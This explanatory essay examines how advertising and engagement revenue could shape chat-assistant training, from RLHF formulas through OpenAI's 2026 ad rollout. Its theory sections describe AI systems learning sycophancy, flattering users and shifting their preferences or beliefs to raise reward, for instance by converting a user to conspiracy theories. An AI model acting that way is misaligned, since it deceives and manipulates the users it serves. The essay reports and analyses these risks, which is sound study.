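# Advertising, engagement revenue and the training of conversational AI

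## How chat assistants are trained and paid for

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. These models are expensive to build and run. The companies that offer the assistants earn the money back from subscriptions, business customers and, on a large scale since 2026, advertising.

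OpenAI decides which answers to reward when it trains the models behind ChatGPT, and since early 2026 it has also sold advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers. Many advertisers pay only when a user clicks. A version of ChatGPT whose users clicked more or came back more often would therefore earn more, and OpenAI has the records to identify that version. The question is whether this income pushes training toward persuasion, agreeable personalities and features that bring people back, and away from abilities that make AI safer.

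OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The company concedes in the same post that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that departs from the rules, so even a sincere commitment does not guarantee that its models will follow it.

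### From raw model to assistant

After its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, a language model can only continue the text it is given. In the next stage, called post-training, examples and rewards shape how it behaves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A version of Meta's Llama model without post-training gave the right name and then continued into unrelated scraps of web pages, while a model with post-training gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped.

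Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers to many questions. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model drafts two answers (both adapted from Lambert). One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and encourages the user to rest.

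1. A human annotator reads both and marks the better one. Say it is the warm one.
2. Developers gather a great many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will favour. It assigns each answer a number. In the usual form, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the warm answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the prediction is that about 73% of people would pick the warm one. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices.
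3. The chat model now answers many prompts, several times each. The reward model scores the results, and an algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the change.

The updated model tends to respond warmly when someone mentions panic. This may well be an improvement, but nobody involved in the training found out how the presentation went.

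The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep replacing the preference data, safety policies and reward models. In each round, developers can decide again what counts as a good answer.

For some tasks, developers can replace the human judge with a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Developers now use such checks heavily in post-training. No comparable check exists for conversation, where the choice of reward matters most.

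### Proxies and engagement metrics

A company that wants to reward benefit to the user cannot measure it directly, so it has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The annotator's choice between answers is already a proxy. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rests on the assumption that people who compare answers in a controlled setting want what users will want. When a model is heavily optimised for a proxy, results on the real goal tend to improve for a while and then get worse, an instance of Goodhart's law. The symptoms Lambert lists from early chat models include over-apologising, empty hedging and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

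One possible remedy is to learn from user signals, such as when real users regenerate an answer they dislike, close the tab, press the thumbs-up or write back angrily. These signals bring training closer to actual use, though Lambert warns that reinforcement learning may become more prone to exploit a reward as developers make it more specific. They also bring training closer to the numbers a company uses to judge its product as a business.

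Those numbers are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product. The simplest is a count of active users over a day, week or month. OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2026. *The WAU effect*, an industry analysis from Mobile Dev Memo, calls the weekly window a curious choice, since companies report monthly figures for most consumer products. Retention is the share of users still using the product a set number of days after starting. Companies also count messages and measure how long conversations last.

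*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes the models behind the companion characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are chatbots with a persistent personality, offered as friends or entertainers. The paper uses two main metrics and defines them unusually exactly.

- Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. If the periods are days, somebody who chats on two days out of seven contributes 2/7.
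- Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Because it leaves out everyone with zero use, a change that drives away casual users can raise depth without anyone chatting more.

To compare two models, the team runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the metrics after a week. For individual answers, one signal it uses is whether the user replies within ten minutes. People reply when an answer delights them, but also when it is wrong and they want to correct it.

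Return visits are an ambiguous measure of whether a chat assistant benefits people. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Sometimes it does, but a person who comes back because last week's tax question went well looks the same in retention data as one who comes back out of loneliness, so return rates need other evidence before they can be used to measure benefit.

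### What each kind of income pays for

A subscription business depends on customers deciding, each month or year, that the service is still worth the fee. Under a flat fee, a longer conversation uses more computing power but brings in no extra revenue, so a company funded by subscriptions has some reason to want short, successful visits. It also has a reason to want customers to use the service regularly, since people renew what they use. In January 2026, OpenAI priced its cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, at $8 a month in the United States. It announced ads for that plan and the free version, but not for its more expensive plans.

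Businesses pay to get work done, either through workplace subscriptions or by connecting their own software to the model through an API (a programming interface) and paying according to use. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that API spending grows in direct proportion to the results delivered, and she makes this a principle of the whole company. That is generous, because API charges generally depend on the amount of text processed, so a program that takes twenty steps where five would do runs up a larger bill. Still, a business customer can often test whether the code runs or the report adds up, and can switch to another provider.

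Online advertising has two standard prices, cost per thousand showings and cost per click, according to Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by showings, so ten clicks on a thousand showings make 1%. A conversion is the later action the advertiser ultimately wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ChatGPT campaigns were bidding for clicks or conversions, and that advertisers were using tracking tools to connect an ad with what happened afterwards. An assistant can also support advertising without showing ads itself. Qiu and Mei note that Meta says it may use conversations with Meta AI to personalise the ads on its other platforms.

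Under a commission model, the company takes a cut when a user buys something through its assistant. Several companies have built systems for buying in chat, including OpenAI with Instant Checkout and Perplexity with Instant Buy. According to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Ads*, an industry report, OpenAI later changed its system to send buyers to the merchants' own shops, and it is not yet clear what form these purchases will take. A commission gives the company advising the user a financial interest in whether they buy anything and, where rates differ, in which product they choose.

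Most large companies mix these sources, which changes their incentives. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's wish for "a diverse revenue model". *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a single dominant platform, treats answer quality, the amount of advertising and the subscription price as one decision. Ads can make an answer less useful, but a more capable assistant also makes its ad space more valuable, so ad income can pay for better answers. In this model, a legal cap on ads would reduce their interference with answers but also remove some of the money for improving them. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) gives users an alternative, such as a rival service. The company then does best to show an ad only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which includes keeping the user and perhaps selling a subscription. In both models,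 the effect of advertising depends on how much users notice and how easily they can leave, so it need not make an assistant worse.

### Which capabilities come first

The order in which a company develops abilities can matter even if it will develop most of them eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in *Existential Risks* (2002), under the name differential technological development. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and protective gear should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating machines should come before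 the machines themselves.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop the idea for policy and apply it to synthetic biology and AI. They count defences, safety measures and safer substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of coal, as risk-reducing technologies. The approach works only if someone can both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. They conclude, probably correctly, that both conditions can sometimes be met.

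Risk-reducing capabilities are skills that make AI safer or help people guard against its dangers. They include finding faults in other models, repairing software flaws, and reporting uncertainty honestly, so that users know when an answer is a guess and can check it. OpenAI lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills on which trust in more autonomous systems will depend.

It is not always clear which capabilities are protective. A model that finds a software flaw helps attackers as much as defenders until someone fixes the flaw, and Bostrom would call an advance that helps both sides equally neutral. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, despite its dangers, because it might reduce so many other dangers. Protective capabilities can also be commercially valuable, since banks, for example, will pay for secure code. The narrower worry about engagement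 revenue is that it may favour skills such as persuasion and charm over skills that users don't immediately appreciate, such as telling them that the evidence is thin.

### Two routes from revenue to capability

Revenue can affect what a model becomes good at in two separate ways. In the first, a commercial metric enters the training signal. Meta's companion characters are the clearest published case, as Nie and colleagues describe their models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The team could not train directly on a figure like weekly activity, so it built proxies. Annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to select training examples. Finally, it measured each new version in A/B tests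 on live users. Even a company that keeps engagement out of the reward is selecting for retention if its managers repeatedly release whichever version retains more users in such tests.

A company can sell ads without opening this route if it trains one system to choose ads and leaves the system that writes answers alone. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes such an ad selector in Microsoft's Copilot, which looks for suitable moments in a conversation and then retrieves and ranks ads. In a 20-day trial, it raised revenue per thousand impressions by 22%. The commercial signal shaped the choice of ads, and the result gives no reason to think it affected the answers. This separation depends on company policy, though, and developers ordinarily build product goals into a model during post-training. Lambert calls RLHF the meeting point of model and product because developers can try a new feature most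 quickly there, then move it into earlier stages of training if it succeeds.

In the second route, a company allocates money, chips and people according to the revenue it expects, and no metric is part of the reward. Friar calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI, writes that "revenue funds the next wave of compute", and says that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI's goal is $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030. A company with that goal has reason to put engineers on shopping, memory and personalisation, which takes them away from other work. The same income could pay for safety research that would otherwise go unfunded, so the direction of the effect is an open question.

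The two routes call for different evidence. Researchers can test the first by training two copies of a model, rewarding one of them for clicks or approval, and comparing what they do. Published training methods also help, because they show whether a company feeds such signals back at all. Researchers cannot rerun a company's budget, so for the second route they rely on spending figures, job titles and executives' statements. These show what the company did, but not what it would have built under another business model. Friar's figures illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's computing power grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 and its annualised revenue about tenfold, and Friar thinks each drove the other, with chips bringing in customers and customers paying for chips. Even if a company fully kept a promise to train answers for the user's benefit, revenue could still influence what it builds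 through the second route, because the promise does not commit it to building any particular capability first.

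## Theory: why rewarding attention or approval could change an assistant

### How training magnifies a small difference

If users are slightly more likely to return after one kind of answer, training on return visits can make that kind of answer dominate. The mathematics of RLHF shows how far this can go. Developers look for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

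The reference model is the assistant as it stood before this stage of training. Divergence (technically, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's. Developers choose the number β, and a higher β makes it more costly to move away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

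new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z.

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The reference model is equally likely to give a candid answer, which explains the flaw, or a flattering one, which praises the plan. The company sets the reward equal to the chance that the user returns the next day, which is 0.50 after the candid answer and 0.55 after the flattering one. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.05/β).

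- If β is 0.05, the odds become e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model flatters about 73% of the time.
- If β is 0.01, the odds become e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, and the model flatters about 99% of the time.

The company gains rather little. With the higher β, its return rate rises from 52.5% to 53.7%, while candid answers fall from half of the total to about a quarter. With the lower β, the return rate rises to 55.0% and almost no answers are candid.

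Only differences in reward matter in the formula, so the company could protect candour by adding 0.05 to the reward for pointing out the flaw, which would keep the two answers equally likely. The result also depends on how often the reference model flatters. If it did so only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.05 would leave the figure below 3%, but β at 0.01 would raise it to 60%.

Real training only approximates this solution, and real models choose among far more than two answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, comparing the average rewards of sycophantic and corrective answers is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase. Under strong optimization,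 a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can increase it even where corrective answers earn more on average.

The problem also arises if a company doesn't change the model but uses the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts. Suppose each draft is equally likely to be flattering or candid, and a flattering answer to the business plan always scores higher, even if only slightly. With four drafts, the user sees a candid answer only when all four are candid, which happens one time in sixteen.

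Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare answers, because optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but does not create one. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward, and this difference changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested.

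More agreement does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reported an experiment in which talking to a chatbot made participants' behaviour less polarised on average, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. The formula predicts that a model will do more of whatever brings users back, but evidence about users is needed to tell whether that hurts them.

### When the assistant can change the user

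The example above treats the user's tastes as fixed. If an assistant can change them, it can also raise its reward by making the user easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can choose to show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him, although the original Bob would never have wanted this.

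Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time implicitly follow this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF may be worse in one respect, because annotators judge an answer after reading it has already affected them. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can improve the score within a single exchange.

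One possible defence is to shorten the training horizon, so that a system is rewarded only for what happens soon after it acts. The system then cannot learn forms of influence that take many steps or benefit from those that work slowly. But a short horizon also favours clickbait, which attracts clicks but later loses users' trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Chat companies face the same trade-off. A reward for getting a reply within ten minutes, one of the signals Meta uses, could encourage the conversational equivalent of clickbait, while a reward for months of use could encourage a system to gradually change what users want.

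A better objective is hard to specify. Training on the user's initial preferences can lock them in, so a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after the influence, would like the result at least as much as having no AI system. In Bob's case, that leaves the system with nothing to do. The numbers alone are also not enough to judge whether influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe a tutor who brings a reluctant pupil to love mathematics.

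A system can also improve its score by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning to predict better, but also by making readers' interests more predictable or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

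In simple tests, ordinary training algorithms almost always ignored such opportunities. The algorithms often exploited them once the researchers added an outer loop, which ran several learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated news service, the outer loop produced more accurate recommenders, but readers' interests also drifted further and the audience changed faster, usually until it consisted of a single type of reader. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it shows that selection can exploit them but not how strong they are among real readers.

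A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant wins an A/B test is running a similar outer loop. That loop could reward the assistant for changing its users, even if training rewards each answer only for its immediate result. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

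Good reasoning may not protect users from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between such a chatbot and a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and finds that even this user can spiral into delusion. The paper also considers a chatbot that can give only true information but can select which truths to mention, and whose developers still train it for engagement and approval.

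### Impulses and considered preferences

Rewarding attention can backfire even if nobody's preferences change, because people often do things they would rather not do, on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied it may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

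Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self gets an average value v from each item, such as a post or video, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. With probability p, the item also hooks the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next item even if the considered self has had enough. The authors call p "moreishness". The expected results of a visit are:

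- benefit to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p);
- session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula is the time the user spends after wanting to stop. It makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
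| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 items | 0 |
| Higher still | 0 items | 0 |

Session length doubles while the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the considered self expects a net loss and stays away, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Better content that held the user's interest for longer would also lengthen sessions, and the platform could not distinguish the two cases by session length alone. Even a platform that cared only about its users could therefore mistake longer sessions for a sign that they were better off.

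Making content more moreish can benefit both the user's impulsive and reflective selves, up to a point, if it also makes each item more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds of posts and videos, but many chats end naturally when the user has an answer. Their model fits better where an assistant ends each answer with a tempting offer to continue. It also assumes that users correctly anticipate their own weakness, which is why the benefit of visiting never falls below zero. Users who misjudge that weakness could end up worse off than if they had never visited.

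### What an extra message is worth

Extra messages affect a company's profits differently depending on how it charges. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer costs one cent to generate. Fifty extra messages then cost a flat-fee seller 50 cents and bring in nothing. If an ad seller shows an ad with each answer, charges $2 a click and gets clicks on 1% of the ads, it earns two cents per answer and makes a profit of 50 cents on the fifty messages. If users clicked on only 0.4% of the ads, it would lose money. An ad seller therefore has most reason to prolong conversations about things people buy, such as holidays and kitchens.

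However, both sellers want the customer to come back next month. The reward in the business-plan example was the chance of a return visit, which both sellers value, so a subscription company that trained on it would get the same 73% or 99% flattery. A company that drops ads no longer has a reason to prolong each conversation, but it still has a reason to please users so that they renew.

Showing many ads can also reduce renewals. In the simulations in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, companies that did so earned more at first, but they lost users and were slower to gain subscribers, even though the model allows that ads push some people to pay for an ad-free plan. Removing the ads later did not fully repair the damage. The company in this model decides only whether to attach an ad to an answer, so the results do not show whether it would change the answer itself.

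### Who pays when ads fund the service

*Monetizing Intelligence* models a single company that publishes a menu of plans and commits to it. Customers differ only in how much they value quality, and the company cannot observe this difference. Each improvement in answer quality costs the company more than the last. Ads do harm either by steering the advice or by making wary users trust it less and share less about themselves. Many of the results depend on the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable. The paper bases this assumption on companies' descriptions of their ad systems, which do not measure the effect.

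Without ads, the company in the model gives nothing useful to the half of its customers who value quality least. A good cheap plan would earn little from them and would tempt others away from the expensive plans. Ad revenue can make such a plan worthwhile. One of the paper's charts assumes that the maximum amount of advertising destroys 60% of an answer's usefulness. With the values in that chart, the paper's formulas divide customers as follows, from those who value quality least to those who value it most:

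- The bottom 25% get no useful service, with or without ads.
- The next 42% get useful service with the maximum amount of advertising, and all of them are better off than they would be under subscriptions alone.
- The next 18% see fewer ads but get worse service than under subscriptions alone, and are worse off.
- The top 15% get the same ad-free service as before at a higher price.

Ads make the middle plans less attractive. This leaves people who never see an ad with a worse alternative, so they pay more. Total welfare, including the company's profit, still rises.

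A legal limit on ads can help consumers, but a ban is not necessarily the best limit. In an example where ads do more damage, the total benefit to consumers is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. But in markets where some customers get no useful service, introducing a slight limit makes consumers worse off, because it removes money that was paying for service near the bottom. Cheaper computing helps consumers, because the company responds with better answers and no more ads for anyone, though it may still earn more from advertising in total.

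The model takes the harm from each ad as given, so it can show who bears the harm of commercial influence but not whether a company would train its assistant to exert more of it. It also leaves out the possibility that users gradually lose trust, which would make the company's future ads less valuable.

### Selling influence inside an answer

OpenAI places ChatGPT's ads below the answer, but economists and computer scientists have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to affect the answer itself. Depending on the design, advertisers compete over each token (a word or part of a word), a sentence or a whole response.

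Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, hold an auction for each sentence. Their main example is a three-sentence answer to the question "What can I visit on a trip to Hawaii?" Five advertisers compete with each other and with organic content, meaning unsponsored material such as a Wikipedia page. For the first sentence, the auction works like this:

1. The system scores how relevant each source is. The organic content gets 0.80.
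2. The platform decides how much the organic content is worth. In this example the formula is 2 × 0.80^0.8, or about 1.67. Dividing that by an ad's relevance gives the lowest bid the platform will accept for it, so less relevant ads have to bid more.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Minimum bid | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (lodging) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing (flights) | 3 | 0.62 | 2.70 | Yes |
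| WanderBite (restaurants) | 2 | 0.61 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 2 | 0.49 | 3.41 | No |

3. The system rescales the relevance of the remaining sources so that the figures add up to 1. It then multiplies each figure by exp(score/λ) and rescales again. An ad's score is its bid times its rescaled relevance, and the organic content's score is its assigned value on the same scale.
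4. The results are the probabilities with which the system picks a source for the sentence. With λ at 1, TropicStay and the organic content each have about a 35% chance, and SunWing has 30%. The model then writes a sentence based on the source that wins.
5. The winner pays only if the user clicks. The payment rule ensures that no advertiser can gain by bidding more or less than a click is really worth to it. If TropicStay won, it would pay about 2.52 per click.

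The third step uses the same formula as RLHF, with money in place of the reward and λ in place of β. At a λ of 0.1, TropicStay's chance would rise to 59% and the organic content's chance would fall to 14%.

The minimum bids limit the damage. An earlier design, which put an ad in every sentence, worked NovaSkin's skincare products into the advice about Hawaii. Over 100 trials, Han and Dai's auction inserted an average of 2.15 ads per answer and earned 1.64 per ad, compared with three ads at 1.13 each under the earlier design, so total revenue was about the same. When neither design could use the same advertiser twice, Han and Dai's still earned more per ad but less overall, so improving quality sometimes reduced revenue.

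The researchers measured "quality" by how similar an answer was to one without ads, which doesn't show whether the answer was accurate or good for the user. They also assume that relevance is proportional to the click-through rate, so ads that attract clicks count as relevant. The protection also depends on the value that the platform assigns to organic content. If the platform halved that value, both WanderBite and NovaSkin would qualify.

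Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose letting advertisers pay to alter a model's internal activity. Their method identifies the artificial neurons most closely linked to a brand name, such as a hotel chain, and amplifies them while the model writes. An advertiser chooses from a menu of prices, and paying more amplifies more neurons and makes the model more likely to recommend the brand. The platform sets its prices to maximise revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality, so it charges more for influence that makes answers noticeably worse. But the platform chooses the weight, and another language model estimates the quality. The influence would also be hard to disclose, because it could affect every sentence without producing a separate ad to label.

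### What could hold these incentives back

A company can avoid selling influence over answers by keeping its ad system separate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* that the model first write a complete answer without ads. An auction then places finished ads between passages without changing the answer's sentences or their order. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines and never see the conversation. The platform can check every ad in advance and label it. A laptop could run the auction for 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions in about 1.25 seconds.

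This separation protects an answer from the bids placed on it. But an answer that discusses hotels creates a space for a hotel ad, and a longer answer creates more spaces. Separation therefore works only if the company also keeps ad results out of training and out of decisions about which version of the assistant to release.

A company's reputation gives it another reason for restraint. Suppose steering a recommendation earns an extra 10 cents today, and the customer is worth $20 in future revenue. Steering is profitable only if it raises the chance of losing that customer by less than half a percentage point. Users do seem to care. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, about 65% called ads in AI answers unacceptable, 4% called them acceptable, and many worried about hidden influence. But the risk of losing customers deters a company only if customers can detect the steering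 and the company expects to be around long enough to miss their revenue. It does little to prevent flattery, since the user with the flawed business plan was more likely to come back after being flattered.

Competition makes it easier for dissatisfied users to leave, and in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* a company shows fewer ads when it has rivals. Competition might also reward honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models two AI systems, one well informed and one not, that compete for the approval of an evaluator with some knowledge. A system can improve its chances by telling her what she already believes. In the equilibrium the paper studies, she counters this by choosing the more surprising answer when both fit what she knows, and the well-informed system tells the truth.

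This is plausible for a programmer who can run the code or a doctor who knows the patient, but less so for someone asking whether their novel is any good, who may have no independent way to judge the answer and may prefer the kinder one. If most users choose that way, companies will compete to offer kinder answers.

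## Company records: advertising in chat assistants

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the reversal to internal documents in which OpenAI projected that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI says that ads pay for free access, which is compatible with the Center's account because serving free users is expensive.

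OpenAI's announcements since then show what the company promised, what it sells and how fast sales grew. They are weaker evidence about training because OpenAI wrote them partly to reassure users and attract advertisers.

### The promises of January 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

- **Mission alignment.** Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
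- **Answer independence.** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are separate from answers and carry a label.
- **Conversation privacy.** Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data.
- **Choice and control.** Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
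- **Long-term value.** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The promise about time spent covers only one engagement metric and does not mention return visits, which OpenAI tracks, or ad clicks, which many advertisers now pay for. The answer independence principle is broader. On a natural reading, it forbids training ChatGPT to give answers that sell more, though the principles do not mention training data.

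OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Someone looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. OpenAI showed no ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

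In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. It gave no figures and did not define the measures. A low dismissal rate does not show that users welcome ads, because people also leave ads alone when they do not notice them. Trust could also hold steady even if ChatGPT's answers had changed in ways users could not detect.

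### From showings to clicks

Advertisers on ChatGPT at first paid for each thousand showings, and the price soon fell. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document from March in which StackAdapt, an advertising technology company, offered a thousand showings for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch rate.

On 5 May, OpenAI gave ChatGPT advertisers the option of paying per click. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) argues that many people come to ChatGPT to compare options or make a decision, so a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helpful. The company also opened a beta website where businesses could buy ads directly. It had recently released tools that let advertisers see whether people went on to buy something or sign up.

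OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends a starting bid of at most $3 to $5 per click. At those prices, OpenAI needs three to five clicks per thousand showings to match the $15 it could have earned by charging for the showings. Under the old pricing, OpenAI earned the same amount whether or not people clicked, at least until the advertiser stopped buying ads. It now earns nothing from an ad that no one clicks, so it has a direct financial reason to learn what makes people click.

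OpenAI can use signals about ad results to choose better ads or show them at better moments, without changing ChatGPT's answers. It writes that stronger signals help it match ads to conversations and build systems that optimise for real outcomes. These signals improve the system that selects ads, as similar signals do in Microsoft's Copilot.

By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or later outcomes, and OpenAI had cited an online retailer whose sales from its ads were three times what it spent on them over 28 days. The company chose this success story, which does not show how many of those customers would have bought anyway.

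### The size of the business

Most of the published figures for ChatGPT's ad revenue are run rates, which scale up a recent period to a full year and are easy to misread. Axios said a March Reuters report suggested that OpenAI had earned over $100 million from its American ad test in six weeks. tbreak, a technology site, described the same figure as an annualised run rate, which would mean about $12 million in six weeks.

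OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion on 31 August, when ads were available in more than 40 countries. Two rounds of expansion followed. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the total at 83, but it also reported that OpenAI was adding 26 countries to an earlier 63, which makes 89. The advertiser count is cumulative, so it includes any who tried ChatGPT ads once and stopped.

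According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar, the chief financial officer, said in early December that the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the spike on Cyber Monday, 30 November. Retailers advertise unusually heavily at that time of year, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary business.

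Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts total annualised revenue at about $50 billion, which would make the ad share 4% on the lower figure for ad revenue and 6% on the higher one. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its actual revenue from July to September was $10 billion. Even if ads had brought in money at a rate of $1 billion a year throughout those three months, they would have supplied only 2.5% of the total. Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about $1.70 per person, although many of those users pay for plans without ads or live where OpenAI does not sell them.

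MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) quotes Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott, who said after the August announcement that OpenAI would find it nearly impossible to reach its target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026. Later figures support his prediction. Even if ads earned money at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch until the end of August, $2 billion until Cyber Monday and $3 billion for the rest of the year, the total would be about $1.3 billion.

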